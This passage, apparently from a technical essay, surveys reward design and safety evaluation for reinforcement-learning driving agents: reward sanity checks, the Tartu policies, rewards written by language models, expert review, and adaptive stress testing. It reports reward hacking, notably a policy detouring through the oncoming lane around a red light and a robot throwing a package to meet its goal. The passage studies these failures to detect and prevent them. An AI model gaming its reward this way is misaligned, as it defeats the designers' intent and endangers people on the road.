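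Experts still chose CaRL's soft rules and decided which infractions end an episode. One design principle was that the best possible policy under the reward should also get the best benchmark score. Much of the judgement about good driving therefore came from the people who designed that score, rather than from rules like Roach's.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues wrote their sanity checks mainly to find what a reward gets wrong or leaves out. A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, and failing one of the last three is a warning. They examined in detail ten of the 19 publications they surveyed, usually with help from the original researchers.

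| Check | What the designer looks for | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, without a guarantee | Shaping in 13 of 19 |
| 2. Wrong order | A worse drive that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
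| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic cases, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about that earns or costs nothing | At least one in all 10 |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the driving looks right | All 8 teams that explained their method |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

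Checks 4 and 7 are related. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no catastrophic loopholes because designers had already noticed them and adjusted the reward. Such tuning removes the problems found in the designers' own tests, but nobody knows how the adjusted reward will work elsewhere.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The reward in the original CARLA paper gave 1 point per metre and, by their reconstruction, subtracted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crashing car scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

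Only two of the nine rewards put the parked car first. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated the risk at which driving and staying parked have equal value. If $p$ is the chance of a successful trip, the two are equal when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. Knox and colleagues estimate that it gives 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash, and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Setting off and waiting score the same on average when the chance of a successful crossing is 0.83. The reward therefore favours setting off as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. At that break-even point, the car crashes every 0.11 km on average. The other reward is stricter, but it still breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for drunk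 drivers aged 16 and 17.

The survey covers research from around 2020 and earlier, and one of its nine rewards was for a racing game, where road standards do not apply. Newer rewards can fail too. Under CaRL's reward, a car that crashes halfway scores 49 (50 points minus a penalty of 1), while a parked car scores 0. The reward also gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Knox and colleagues use this comparison to criticise rewards for progress, and say they would much prefer the taxi that cancels.

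### What a crash should cost

Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 100 points per crash, with no discounting. In 10 km it earns 100 points. If it crashes once every 10 km, its total is zero, the same as for a car that stays parked. In general, the penalty at which the two break even is

$$C = g \times D$$

where $g$ is the reward per kilometre and $D$ is the number of kilometres per crash. At 10 points per kilometre, breaking even at the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km takes a penalty of 8.29 million points.

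A penalty that large makes it hard for an agent to start learning. An untrained policy might crash every kilometre, so the agent would gain 10 points per kilometre, lose 8.29 million, and learn to stay parked, much as GT Sophy's early versions pulled over. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that the car would not learn to avoid setting off. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a low penalty and raising it to the real value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well.

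A policy can learn to crash rarely even when the penalty for crashing is small. In Gigaflow, ignoring the smaller reward terms, reaching four waypoints offset the penalty for one crash at 10 metres per second, even for the most careful agents. Yet the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents when driving among copies of itself. A small penalty is enough to make avoiding a crash worthwhile when the car loses little time by doing so.

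The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely means making less progress. If squeezing past a pedestrian saves enough time to drive another 100 metres before the episode ends, it earns the agent 1 extra point. With a crash penalty of 100 points, the manoeuvre raises the agent's expected reward if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 100; with a penalty of 8.29 million, the chance has to be below 1 in 8.29 million. Knox and colleagues' test therefore predicts little about ordinary driving, but it shows how much risk the agent will accept in exchange for a gain.

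### The Tartu policies and their violations

Sisask and colleagues wanted their self-play policies to eventually drive on real streets in Tartu, so they examined the policies' failures closely. They trained two neural networks, a Deep Sets model and a Transformer, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Both scored far below Gigaflow in CARLA.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
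| CARLA, leaderboard test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, combined score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The Transformer scored low in CARLA because it broke traffic rules and failed to finish routes, mostly because it took a wrong turn or got stuck facing another car. It collided with vehicles and pedestrians at rates broadly similar to Gigaflow's. The CARLA maps were also new to the Tartu policies but not to Gigaflow. In Waymax, however, the Transformer was less safe than Gigaflow, colliding in 2.2% of scenarios compared with 0.43%.

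The table gives the full breakdown by cause of the 117 stop-sign violations and the Transformer's 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected.

| Violation | What the car did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | Drove on when no other vehicle required it to wait | 62% |
| Stop sign | Stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| Stop sign | Failed to stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |
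| Red light | Had already crossed the stop line when the light changed | about 84% |
| Red light | Went round the end of the stop line through the oncoming lane | about 16% |

Only the detour through the oncoming lane is clearly reward hacking. Knox and colleagues suggest checking for reward hacking by scoring the drive as it happened, then scoring the same drive with the bad behaviour removed. Crossing the line on red loses the car up to 1 point, as much as it gains from four waypoints, and waiting for green delays every later reward. The detour avoids both the penalty and the delay. The reward already contained two expert hints for staying in lane, but they were too weak to prevent the detour.

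The other red-light violations come from a difference between two simulators. In training, the car was penalized if any part of it touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. Training neither rewarded nor penalized the policy for stopping short of the junction. A tester who saw only CARLA's total of 110 would think the reward hacking was about six times as common as it was.

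A third cause of the stop-sign violations is that Sisask and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty at stop lines. They did so because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu. In 62% of the cases, the car had nobody to yield to, so its behavior would have been correct at a yield sign. In the dangerous 14%, the car failed to yield when it should have, which is wrong at either sign.

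More tests on the Tartu map showed that the policy had learned to avoid collisions but not who should go first. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. This behavior works when both cars run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

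Other scenes resembled the crosswalk example. When a pedestrian was crossing, the policy stopped first in 14% of cases and passed behind them in 71%, much as the rolling policy would. In the remaining 15%, it drove across in front of them. When the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, it stopped in only 39% of cases. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians, so the policy learned to avoid hitting them but not to let them go first.

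Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would close the loophole. The designers would have to exempt cars that entered legally before the light changed, or those cars would have a reason to brake in the middle of the junction. The researchers have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and suggest learning this from human driving instead.

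As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow's designers modelled red lights in nearly the same way, yet its policy ran very few of them. The same gap in a reward can apparently stay hidden in one training run and appear in another, so good behaviour by one policy does not prove that the reward is sound.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as computer code, which might free designers from choosing terms and weights by hand. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), the user describes the desired behaviour in words, and the system repeats five steps:

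1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes several candidate reward functions.
2. A filter discards the candidates that fit earlier judgements worst.
3. RL trains one agent on each remaining candidate.
4. A model that can interpret video, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs, and the system ranks them from the results.
5. A person comments on the best agent, and the comments go into the next request to the language model.

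The filter saves computing time. It takes pairs of driving clips that the video model has already compared and checks which clip the new reward would score higher. Its measure of agreement is

$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $P$ is the number on which the two agree. A reward that agrees on 80 pairs out of 100 gets 0.6, and one that guesses at random gets about 0.

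Ma and colleagues report that the system produced racing agents competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward RL experts and game designers had spent a long time refining. They tested one car on one track. The saving of labour is still impressive, but the method relies on human judgement in several places. People wrote the task description and carefully named and explained the variables the language model could use. One researcher supplied all the feedback on the agents. The models learned what good racing looks like from material people had produced. Finishing positions also gave the researchers an independent check on the agents, which road driving does not offer.

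*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that handle objects. It aims to fix a weakness of Eureka, an earlier system whose language model sees only numerical results when it revises the reward code. In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package, which counted as a success because it reached the target.

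The system splits the instruction into parts, such as "stand behind the package". GPT-5 uses recordings of the trained robot to score each part from 0 to 1, explains what went wrong, and rewrites the reward code. The robot trained with the rewritten code pushed the package as instructed. On the humanoid tasks, the system succeeded about as often as Eureka but followed the instructions better. On 12 tabletop tasks, it averaged 0.95 for following instructions.

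GPT-4.1 gave that score after rating five videos of each policy. Lee and colleagues used a related model to steer the robot's behaviour, so a mistake that both models tend to miss would not lower the score. I would trust the result more if people had rated the videos without knowing which system produced them.

Reviewing video could catch the Tartu detour, since a car on the wrong side of a red light is easy to see. It is much less useful for rare failures. If a policy fails in 1% of its drives, five videos have only about a 5% chance of including a failure. A better model would not change this, because the videos it was given would usually not show the failure.

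Both systems still depend on expert judgement, but they move it from the reward terms to the written instruction and to a model's assessment of what it is shown. This should help with behaviour that people can easily describe or recognise, such as pushing gently. It may also raise the cap, because a language model can try many more kinds of reward than a designer has time for. But if the instruction is to drive like a competent human, a model trained on human descriptions of driving may well give a low score to a safe manoeuvre that no human makes.

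### Prices and preferences

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that designers no longer have to tune weights until the driving looks right. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million when it weighed safety measures against their costs. A designer could combine such figures with the cost of delay and damage. People would still have to decide what dollar value to put on frightening a pedestrian, but others could see the figure and dispute it, which is difficult with a weight that someone adjusted by trial and error.

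Designers can also learn the reward from human comparisons. Reviewers watch two drives, A and B, and say which is better. A common method then fits a reward so that

$$\text{chance that reviewers choose A} = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward of each drive. If reviewers choose A in 80% of comparisons, $G(A)$ has to be about 1.4 points higher than $G(B)$.

At the crosswalk, nearly all reviewers would reject the squeezing policy, so the learned reward would penalise near misses even though no one wrote a rule for them. But suppose 80% of reviewers also prefer the expert's full stop to the rolling policy because it looks more careful. The full stop then earns 1.4 points more, and the agent learns to stop even if rolling is just as safe. Human feedback is therefore better at penalising dangers that reviewers can see than at removing a cap set by their own habits.

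Learned rewards are also hard to check. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate one without already knowing the true reward, and many methods still rely on people to choose the outcomes that the reward measures. Their sanity checks offer a partial test, which designers can apply to any reward that scores a drive. Designers can compare its scores for a crash and a parked car, or for a rolling stop and a full stop at the same distance from the pedestrian, and they can calculate its break-even crash rate.

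## Expert review of behaviour the experts would not have chosen

Anyone who can drive can see that the Tartu policy's detour round the red light is wrong. A manoeuvre is harder to judge when no reviewer has tried it and it may be better than what the reviewer would have done.

### Two ways to misjudge a manoeuvre

Reviewers can reject a safe manoeuvre because it is unfamiliar, much as some players took AlphaGo's move 37 for an operator's mistake. They can also approve an unsafe one because it looks normal. For example, a car might drive past a parked van at an ordinary speed, but too fast to stop if a child ran out from behind it. If no child does, the recording looks like thousands of others.

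In a hypothetical case, a policy performs 1,000 unusual manoeuvres, of which 10 are unsafe. If reviewers catch 80% of the unsafe manoeuvres but also reject 20% of the safe ones, they miss 2 unsafe manoeuvres and reject 198 safe ones.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 206 | 794 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 206 rejections, about 4%, are correct, mostly because safe manoeuvres outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1. For half of their rejections to be correct, the reviewers would have to reject only about 0.8% of the safe manoeuvres.

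The review still helps, because the unsafe share of what passes falls from 1% to 0.25%. A company might accept 198 needless rejections to remove eight dangers. But if the designers retrain the policy to avoid everything the reviewers rejected, 96% of the corrections will steer it away from something safe, and what it does instead may be worse.

A second panel with the same error rates could review the 206 rejected manoeuvres. On average it would reject 6.4 of the unsafe ones and 39.6 of the safe ones, so about 14% of its rejections would be right, but it would let 1.6 more unsafe manoeuvres through. Even these figures hold only if the two panels make unrelated mistakes, and experts who all learned the same rule of thumb will tend to reject the same manoeuvres.

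The van is not in the table at all, because nobody would have picked it out as unusual.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Reviewers might make fewer of these errors if they could learn the concepts the agent uses. The best evidence that this is possible comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that are missing from human games and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

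Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, $z$. The researchers represent a concept as another list, $v$, and measure how strongly a position contains the concept by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written $v \cdot z$. They had no labels for concepts that humans don't know, so they used AlphaZero's own search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play and considers others that turn out worse. The researchers looked for the simplest $v$ that separates the two:

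$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ comes from step $t$ of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ comes from the same step of a worse line, and $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Minimising this sum pushes most of the entries to zero. A list of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

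To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. It was trained on some of the examples and tested on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

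The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted the main patterns in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild $v$ from each set of patterns:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human patterns} - \text{error using AlphaZero's patterns}$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

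Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
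| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up its queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

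The study is small, and Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles or, as they acknowledge, from the grandmasters learning to expect strange moves. They also selected the concepts for being teachable. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but a reviewer of a driving policy cannot set aside ideas that are hard to teach, because an unsafe manoeuvre may depend on one.

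*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of the study, reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. They had found the unfamiliar move but still preferred something closer to what they knew. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the participants included Dommaraju Gukesh and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

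A safety reviewer's task also differs from that of the grandmasters, who were learning to agree with a stronger player, because the reviewer has to find where the stronger player is wrong. Someone who had carefully learned to evaluate ring-shaped groups as KataGo does, for example, would have learned to misjudge them too.

### Human concepts in early and late layers

Reviewers could also look for human concepts inside the agent. For example, they might trust a driving network more if it clearly represented "pedestrian about to cross".

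Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues give a reason for caution in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025). They studied an 18-layer chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Using positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre, they trained simple detectors to recognise each concept from a single layer's activations. The detectors were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would be right about half the time.

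Lomasov and colleagues also tested the detectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are useless. Accuracy in detecting knights on protected advanced squares fell from 84% to 72%. The network's play also drops from grandmaster strength to nearer amateur level in this variant. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers become increasingly unlike human concepts.

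"Alien" may be too strong a word. A late layer needs to keep only what helps to choose the move, so the network may have used a concept earlier and then discarded it. The network also learned by predicting sequences, not by self-play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read accurately from the network of AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues applied their own method to the same labelled positions that Lomasov and colleagues used for standard chess. In two of AlphaZero's late layers, the concept vectors separated new examples correctly 92% and 90% of the time. The two tests are not identical, but they make it unlikely that human concepts always fade in the late layers of a strong player.

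Even so, finding a concept in a network does not show that the network acts on it. A car might represent a waiting pedestrian well in an early layer and still drive on, as the Tartu policy often did.

### Heat maps and the stories people tell about them

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an agent's input image. One common method blurs one small part of the image at a time, measures how much the agent's output changes, and colours the parts where blurring changes it most. The maps are easy to read, which can lead reviewers to trust them too much.

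Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain RL agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, all about Atari games. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. One came from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the area around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. It did not reliably do so when they shifted and mirrored the wall.

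The other two stories come from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the score display, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way round the board. When the researchers altered the displayed score, the agent's results got worse by varying amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more brightly as they approached. The researchers found no substantial link between brightness and distance over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on how brightly the maps highlighted them.

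More recent work has not solved this problem. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) criticises saliency maps made by altering the input for lacking faithfulness, meaning that the highlighted features may not determine the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most saliency experiments still used Atari games. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a more hopeful view of systematic measurements, and describes an earlier analysis in which agents' attention moved closer to human gaze as they improved. That is encouraging for ordinary skills, but a reviewer who used human gaze as the standard would penalise an agent for attending to something useful that people overlook.

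Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody can verify an explanation of a system without knowing independently how the system works. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can trace every pixel back to its cause and check whether an explanation method finds that cause. Their version matches the reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. This is a good way to expose bad explanation methods, but researchers would know only how the console works, and the neural network of an agent playing on it would be as opaque as before.

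Reviewers of a driving policy should test explanations of its behaviour directly. If a saliency map highlights a pedestrian just before the car brakes, they can delete the pedestrian from the simulated scene and see whether the car still brakes. If it does, it may have been reacting to something else, such as the crosswalk.

### What reviewers of a driving policy can use

Reviewers of driving usually have recordings and a few numbers. One of the most common numbers is time-to-collision, which in its simplest form is

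$$\text{time-to-collision} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 4 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 5 seconds. If reviewers flag anything below 3 seconds, they will flag the rolling policy when it is 10 metres from the pedestrian's path and moving at 5 metres per second. The formula gives 2 seconds, although the pedestrian will have left the lane by the time the car arrives. The formula also gives no warning when a car drives a hand's breadth from a cyclist beside it at the same speed, because the closing speed is zero. More elaborate versions predict both paths, but they depend on the pedestrian or cyclist moving as predicted.

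Fixed distances can fill some of these holes. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) wrote hazard rules for training an RL driver in CARLA. One rule penalises moving at 1.5 metres per second or faster within 4 metres of a pedestrian who is in the car's path or entering it. The squeezing policy could evade this rule by moving at 1.4 metres per second, but it would still break a second rule, which penalises coming within 2 metres of an object ahead or 1 metre of one beside the car. The second rule would also penalise a car that edged past a parked van with 90 centimetres to spare, which may be safe on a narrow street.

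Blame rules, like those used in the tests of spiced self-play, sort collisions by who caused them. They are of little use for assessing behaviour that confuses people without causing a crash, such as the Tartu policy's tendency to give way when it had priority.

Reviewers can also look at the critic's estimates of future reward, which Gigaflow's value maps display for different positions on the road. These estimates can reveal where a person would see danger but the critic predicts none. But the critic measures danger only in terms of the reward, and the squeezing and rolling policies at the crosswalk both earn a reward of 8. A confident estimate also doesn't prove that a policy is safe, as KataGo's losses to ring attacks showed.

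| Method | Unsafe behaviour it can miss | Acceptable behaviour it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Passing the van too fast when no child appears | A rolling approach that looks careless |
| Time-to-collision | Riding very close beside a cyclist | A rolling approach while the pedestrian is still in the lane |
| Fixed distances | Driving too fast for what may be hidden behind the van | Edging past an obstacle in a narrow street |
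| Blame rules | Braking for no reason and being hit from behind | Hitting a car that has just swerved in front |
| Critic's estimates | Anything the reward leaves out | A manoeuvre too rare in training for the critic to value correctly |

The methods in several rows examine only what happened on one drive, so none of them accounts for the child behind the van.

### What studies of explanations have measured

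Reviewers might do better if the policy came with an explanation. One popular kind of explanation describes a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied this kind only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Irfan and colleagues recently tried a related idea on a simulated car. Their agent learns a table of values for combinations of seven features, such as speed and the distance to an object. They saved every update to the table, so they could remove particular bad experiences, such as leaving the road, and recompute exactly what the agent would have learned without them. The agent completed the route from 33 of 40 starting points with all its experiences, but from none after they removed the bad experiences from the last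 stage of training.

They then examined 47 decisions that came shortly before one of the altered agents failed. In 46 cases, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the original agent choose the failing action too, and half the groups contained just one experience. In one case, the agent braked and steered left because driving straight on had taken it off the road in training episode 435.

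This is a real explanation, which few saliency maps provide. But in a large neural network each experience affects millions of weights, and repeating the training without one experience would take far more computation. The method also explains decisions by pointing to mistakes that the agent made in training and that the designers had listed as hazards. If the agent never encountered a child behind a van in training, the log contains no such experience to explain its decision. Irfan and colleagues tested whether the explanations were correct but did not test whether they helped anyone judge the driving.

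In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) tested how well 270 people understood an agent in a simulated navigation task, not a driving task. They trained two critics, one to estimate progress and the other to estimate the risk of breaking a safety rule. Participants watched videos of an agent that failed under attack and a patched version that survived. They also received the critics' estimates, a graph summarising the agent's behaviour, or both. They then answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

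| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' estimates | 48% | 69% |
| Graph | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

People understood the unsafe agents less well, and those are the ones a reviewer most needs to understand. When participants had to pick the safer of two agents, between 70% and 93% chose correctly in eight of the nine conditions. In the ninth, where they saw only the critics' estimates, 40% did, which is no better than chance. Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. The explanations were also often wrong. The combined graphs correctly predicted the agents' actions between 32% and 63% of the time.

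Other studies measure something close to the two review errors without using an RL driver. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, had people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city while an assistant suggested turns. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the researchers counted how often people accepted them. Explanations in plain sentences led to fewer mistakes than heat maps or decision trees. However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, planted clues in the wrong ones and taught participants to recognise them, whereas a policy with an unknown flaw provides no such clues.

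*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) tests explanations of simulated driving by measuring whether they help evaluators predict an agent's goal and next action. This is a sensible measure, although someone could predict every move the squeezing policy makes and still not notice that it was dangerous. The study also rates how correct an explanation seems by comparing it with one written by experts. If an agent had a good reason the experts had not thought of, an accurate explanation would get a low mark.

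Explanations can change how people judge a car's driving. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave 232 people explanations of a simulated car's decisions, some of which contained errors. The errors lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability, although the driving was identical. But *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) cites research in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong, and reports conflicting results on whether explanations make people rely on a system too much. Reviewers could therefore reject a safe policy because its explanation is unconvincing, or approve an unsafe one because its explanation is fluent.

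None of these studies asked experienced reviewers to tell an RL driver's safe manoeuvres from its unsafe ones. The 80% and 20% in the example at the start are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured the real figures.

### Judging without knowing the right answer

Reviewers can sometimes find a mistake without knowing what the agent should have done. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions and found, for example, that a superhuman chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. Even a beginner can see that at least one of the two evaluations must be wrong, without knowing which.

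Driving has similar checks. If a car stops for a pedestrian in a grey coat, it should also stop for one in a red coat. If it slows down for a pedestrian three metres from the kerb, it should not speed up when that pedestrian is two metres away. These checks would not penalise the rolling policy for being unusual. But they would pass a policy that squeezed past everyone in the same way, so reviewers would still need a rule about distance.

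A company could also test its reviewers on manoeuvres whose safety it had already established by other means. As with backgammon rollouts, it could rerun each manoeuvre many times from the moment before it began, with pedestrians who hurry, stop or turn back. Many of the 198 wrongly rejected manoeuvres would probably pass, but the drive past the van would fail as soon as a rerun included a child.

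## Reinforcement learning as the tester: finding crashes without an expert's hint

Rerunning a manoeuvre with randomly chosen pedestrians finds failures when they are fairly common, but if a car fails in one crossing in a million, a tester needs about a million simulated crossings to see one. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead has an RL agent control the pedestrian, and the agent learns from each run how to cause a crash. The driving system stays fixed, as KataGo did while researchers trained adversaries to beat it.

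### How the tester learns

The method comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) adapted it to a car approaching a crosswalk in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. At each step, their agent sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Each of these three quantities has two components, so one action is six numbers. The simulator returns only whether a failure has occurred and how likely the agent's action was.

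Let $x_t$ be the agent's action at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulation, and $E$ the set of failures. Written out step by step, the search for the most likely failure is

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad s_T \in E$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is that action's likelihood under the model of real traffic. RL maximises a sum of rewards, not a product of probabilities, so AST takes logarithms:

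$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure has occurred} \\ -\infty & \text{if time runs out without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose one crash takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and another takes three with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The first earns a reward of −3.7 and the second −4.8, so training steers the agent toward the first, which is also more likely (2.5% against 0.8%).

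*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) prints the last line of this reward with a minus sign, which would reward the agent for unlikely actions. The paper's text describes the opposite, and *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) has the correct sign.

The misprint did not affect the 2020 experiments, because they used a substitute for the log-probability. The agent lost points according to how many standard deviations its action was from the model's mean (the Mahalanobis distance). This is convenient, but it means the "most likely failure" in these experiments is only roughly the most likely one. If the model is a bell curve, a pedestrian who makes one move three standard deviations from the mean and then two moves at the mean is about 20 times less likely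 than one who makes three moves of one standard deviation each, yet both lose 3 points.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. It does not bound their total probability. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others that are half as likely add up to 0.5%. Estimating that total requires other methods, such as dense reinforcement learning. The bound also depends on an accurate model of how pedestrians behave, and on the search not getting stuck on a failure that is only locally the most likely.

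### What the distance hint does

A good driving system fails only after a series of unlikely events, and every unlikely action costs the tester reward. Until the agent stumbles on its first crash, the per-step reward teaches it to make the pedestrian walk normally. Experts usually get round this with a hint. In the first car tests, a run that ended without a crash earned

$$-10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times \text{final distance between car and pedestrian in metres}$$

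A run that ended with the pedestrian 10 metres from the car scored −20,000, and one that ended with them 2 metres apart scored −12,000. The agent could therefore learn to bring the pedestrian close to the car before it had caused any collisions.

This hint does not change which failure scores highest, because it applies only to runs without a crash, which all score far below any run with one. But it does influence which sequences the search tries, and the search can try only a tiny fraction of them. For example, a car might brake hard for a false sensor reading while the pedestrian is still 30 metres away, and a van might hit it from behind. Runs that come close to this crash end with the car far from the pedestrian, so the agent learns to avoid them. The search will therefore mostly find cars hitting pedestrians, which is the kind of crash the expert had in mind when writing the hint.

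Some testers depend on experts much more heavily. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, train a nearby vehicle as an "examiner" with the reward

$$r = \sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}} + \cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}} + \text{penalties}$$

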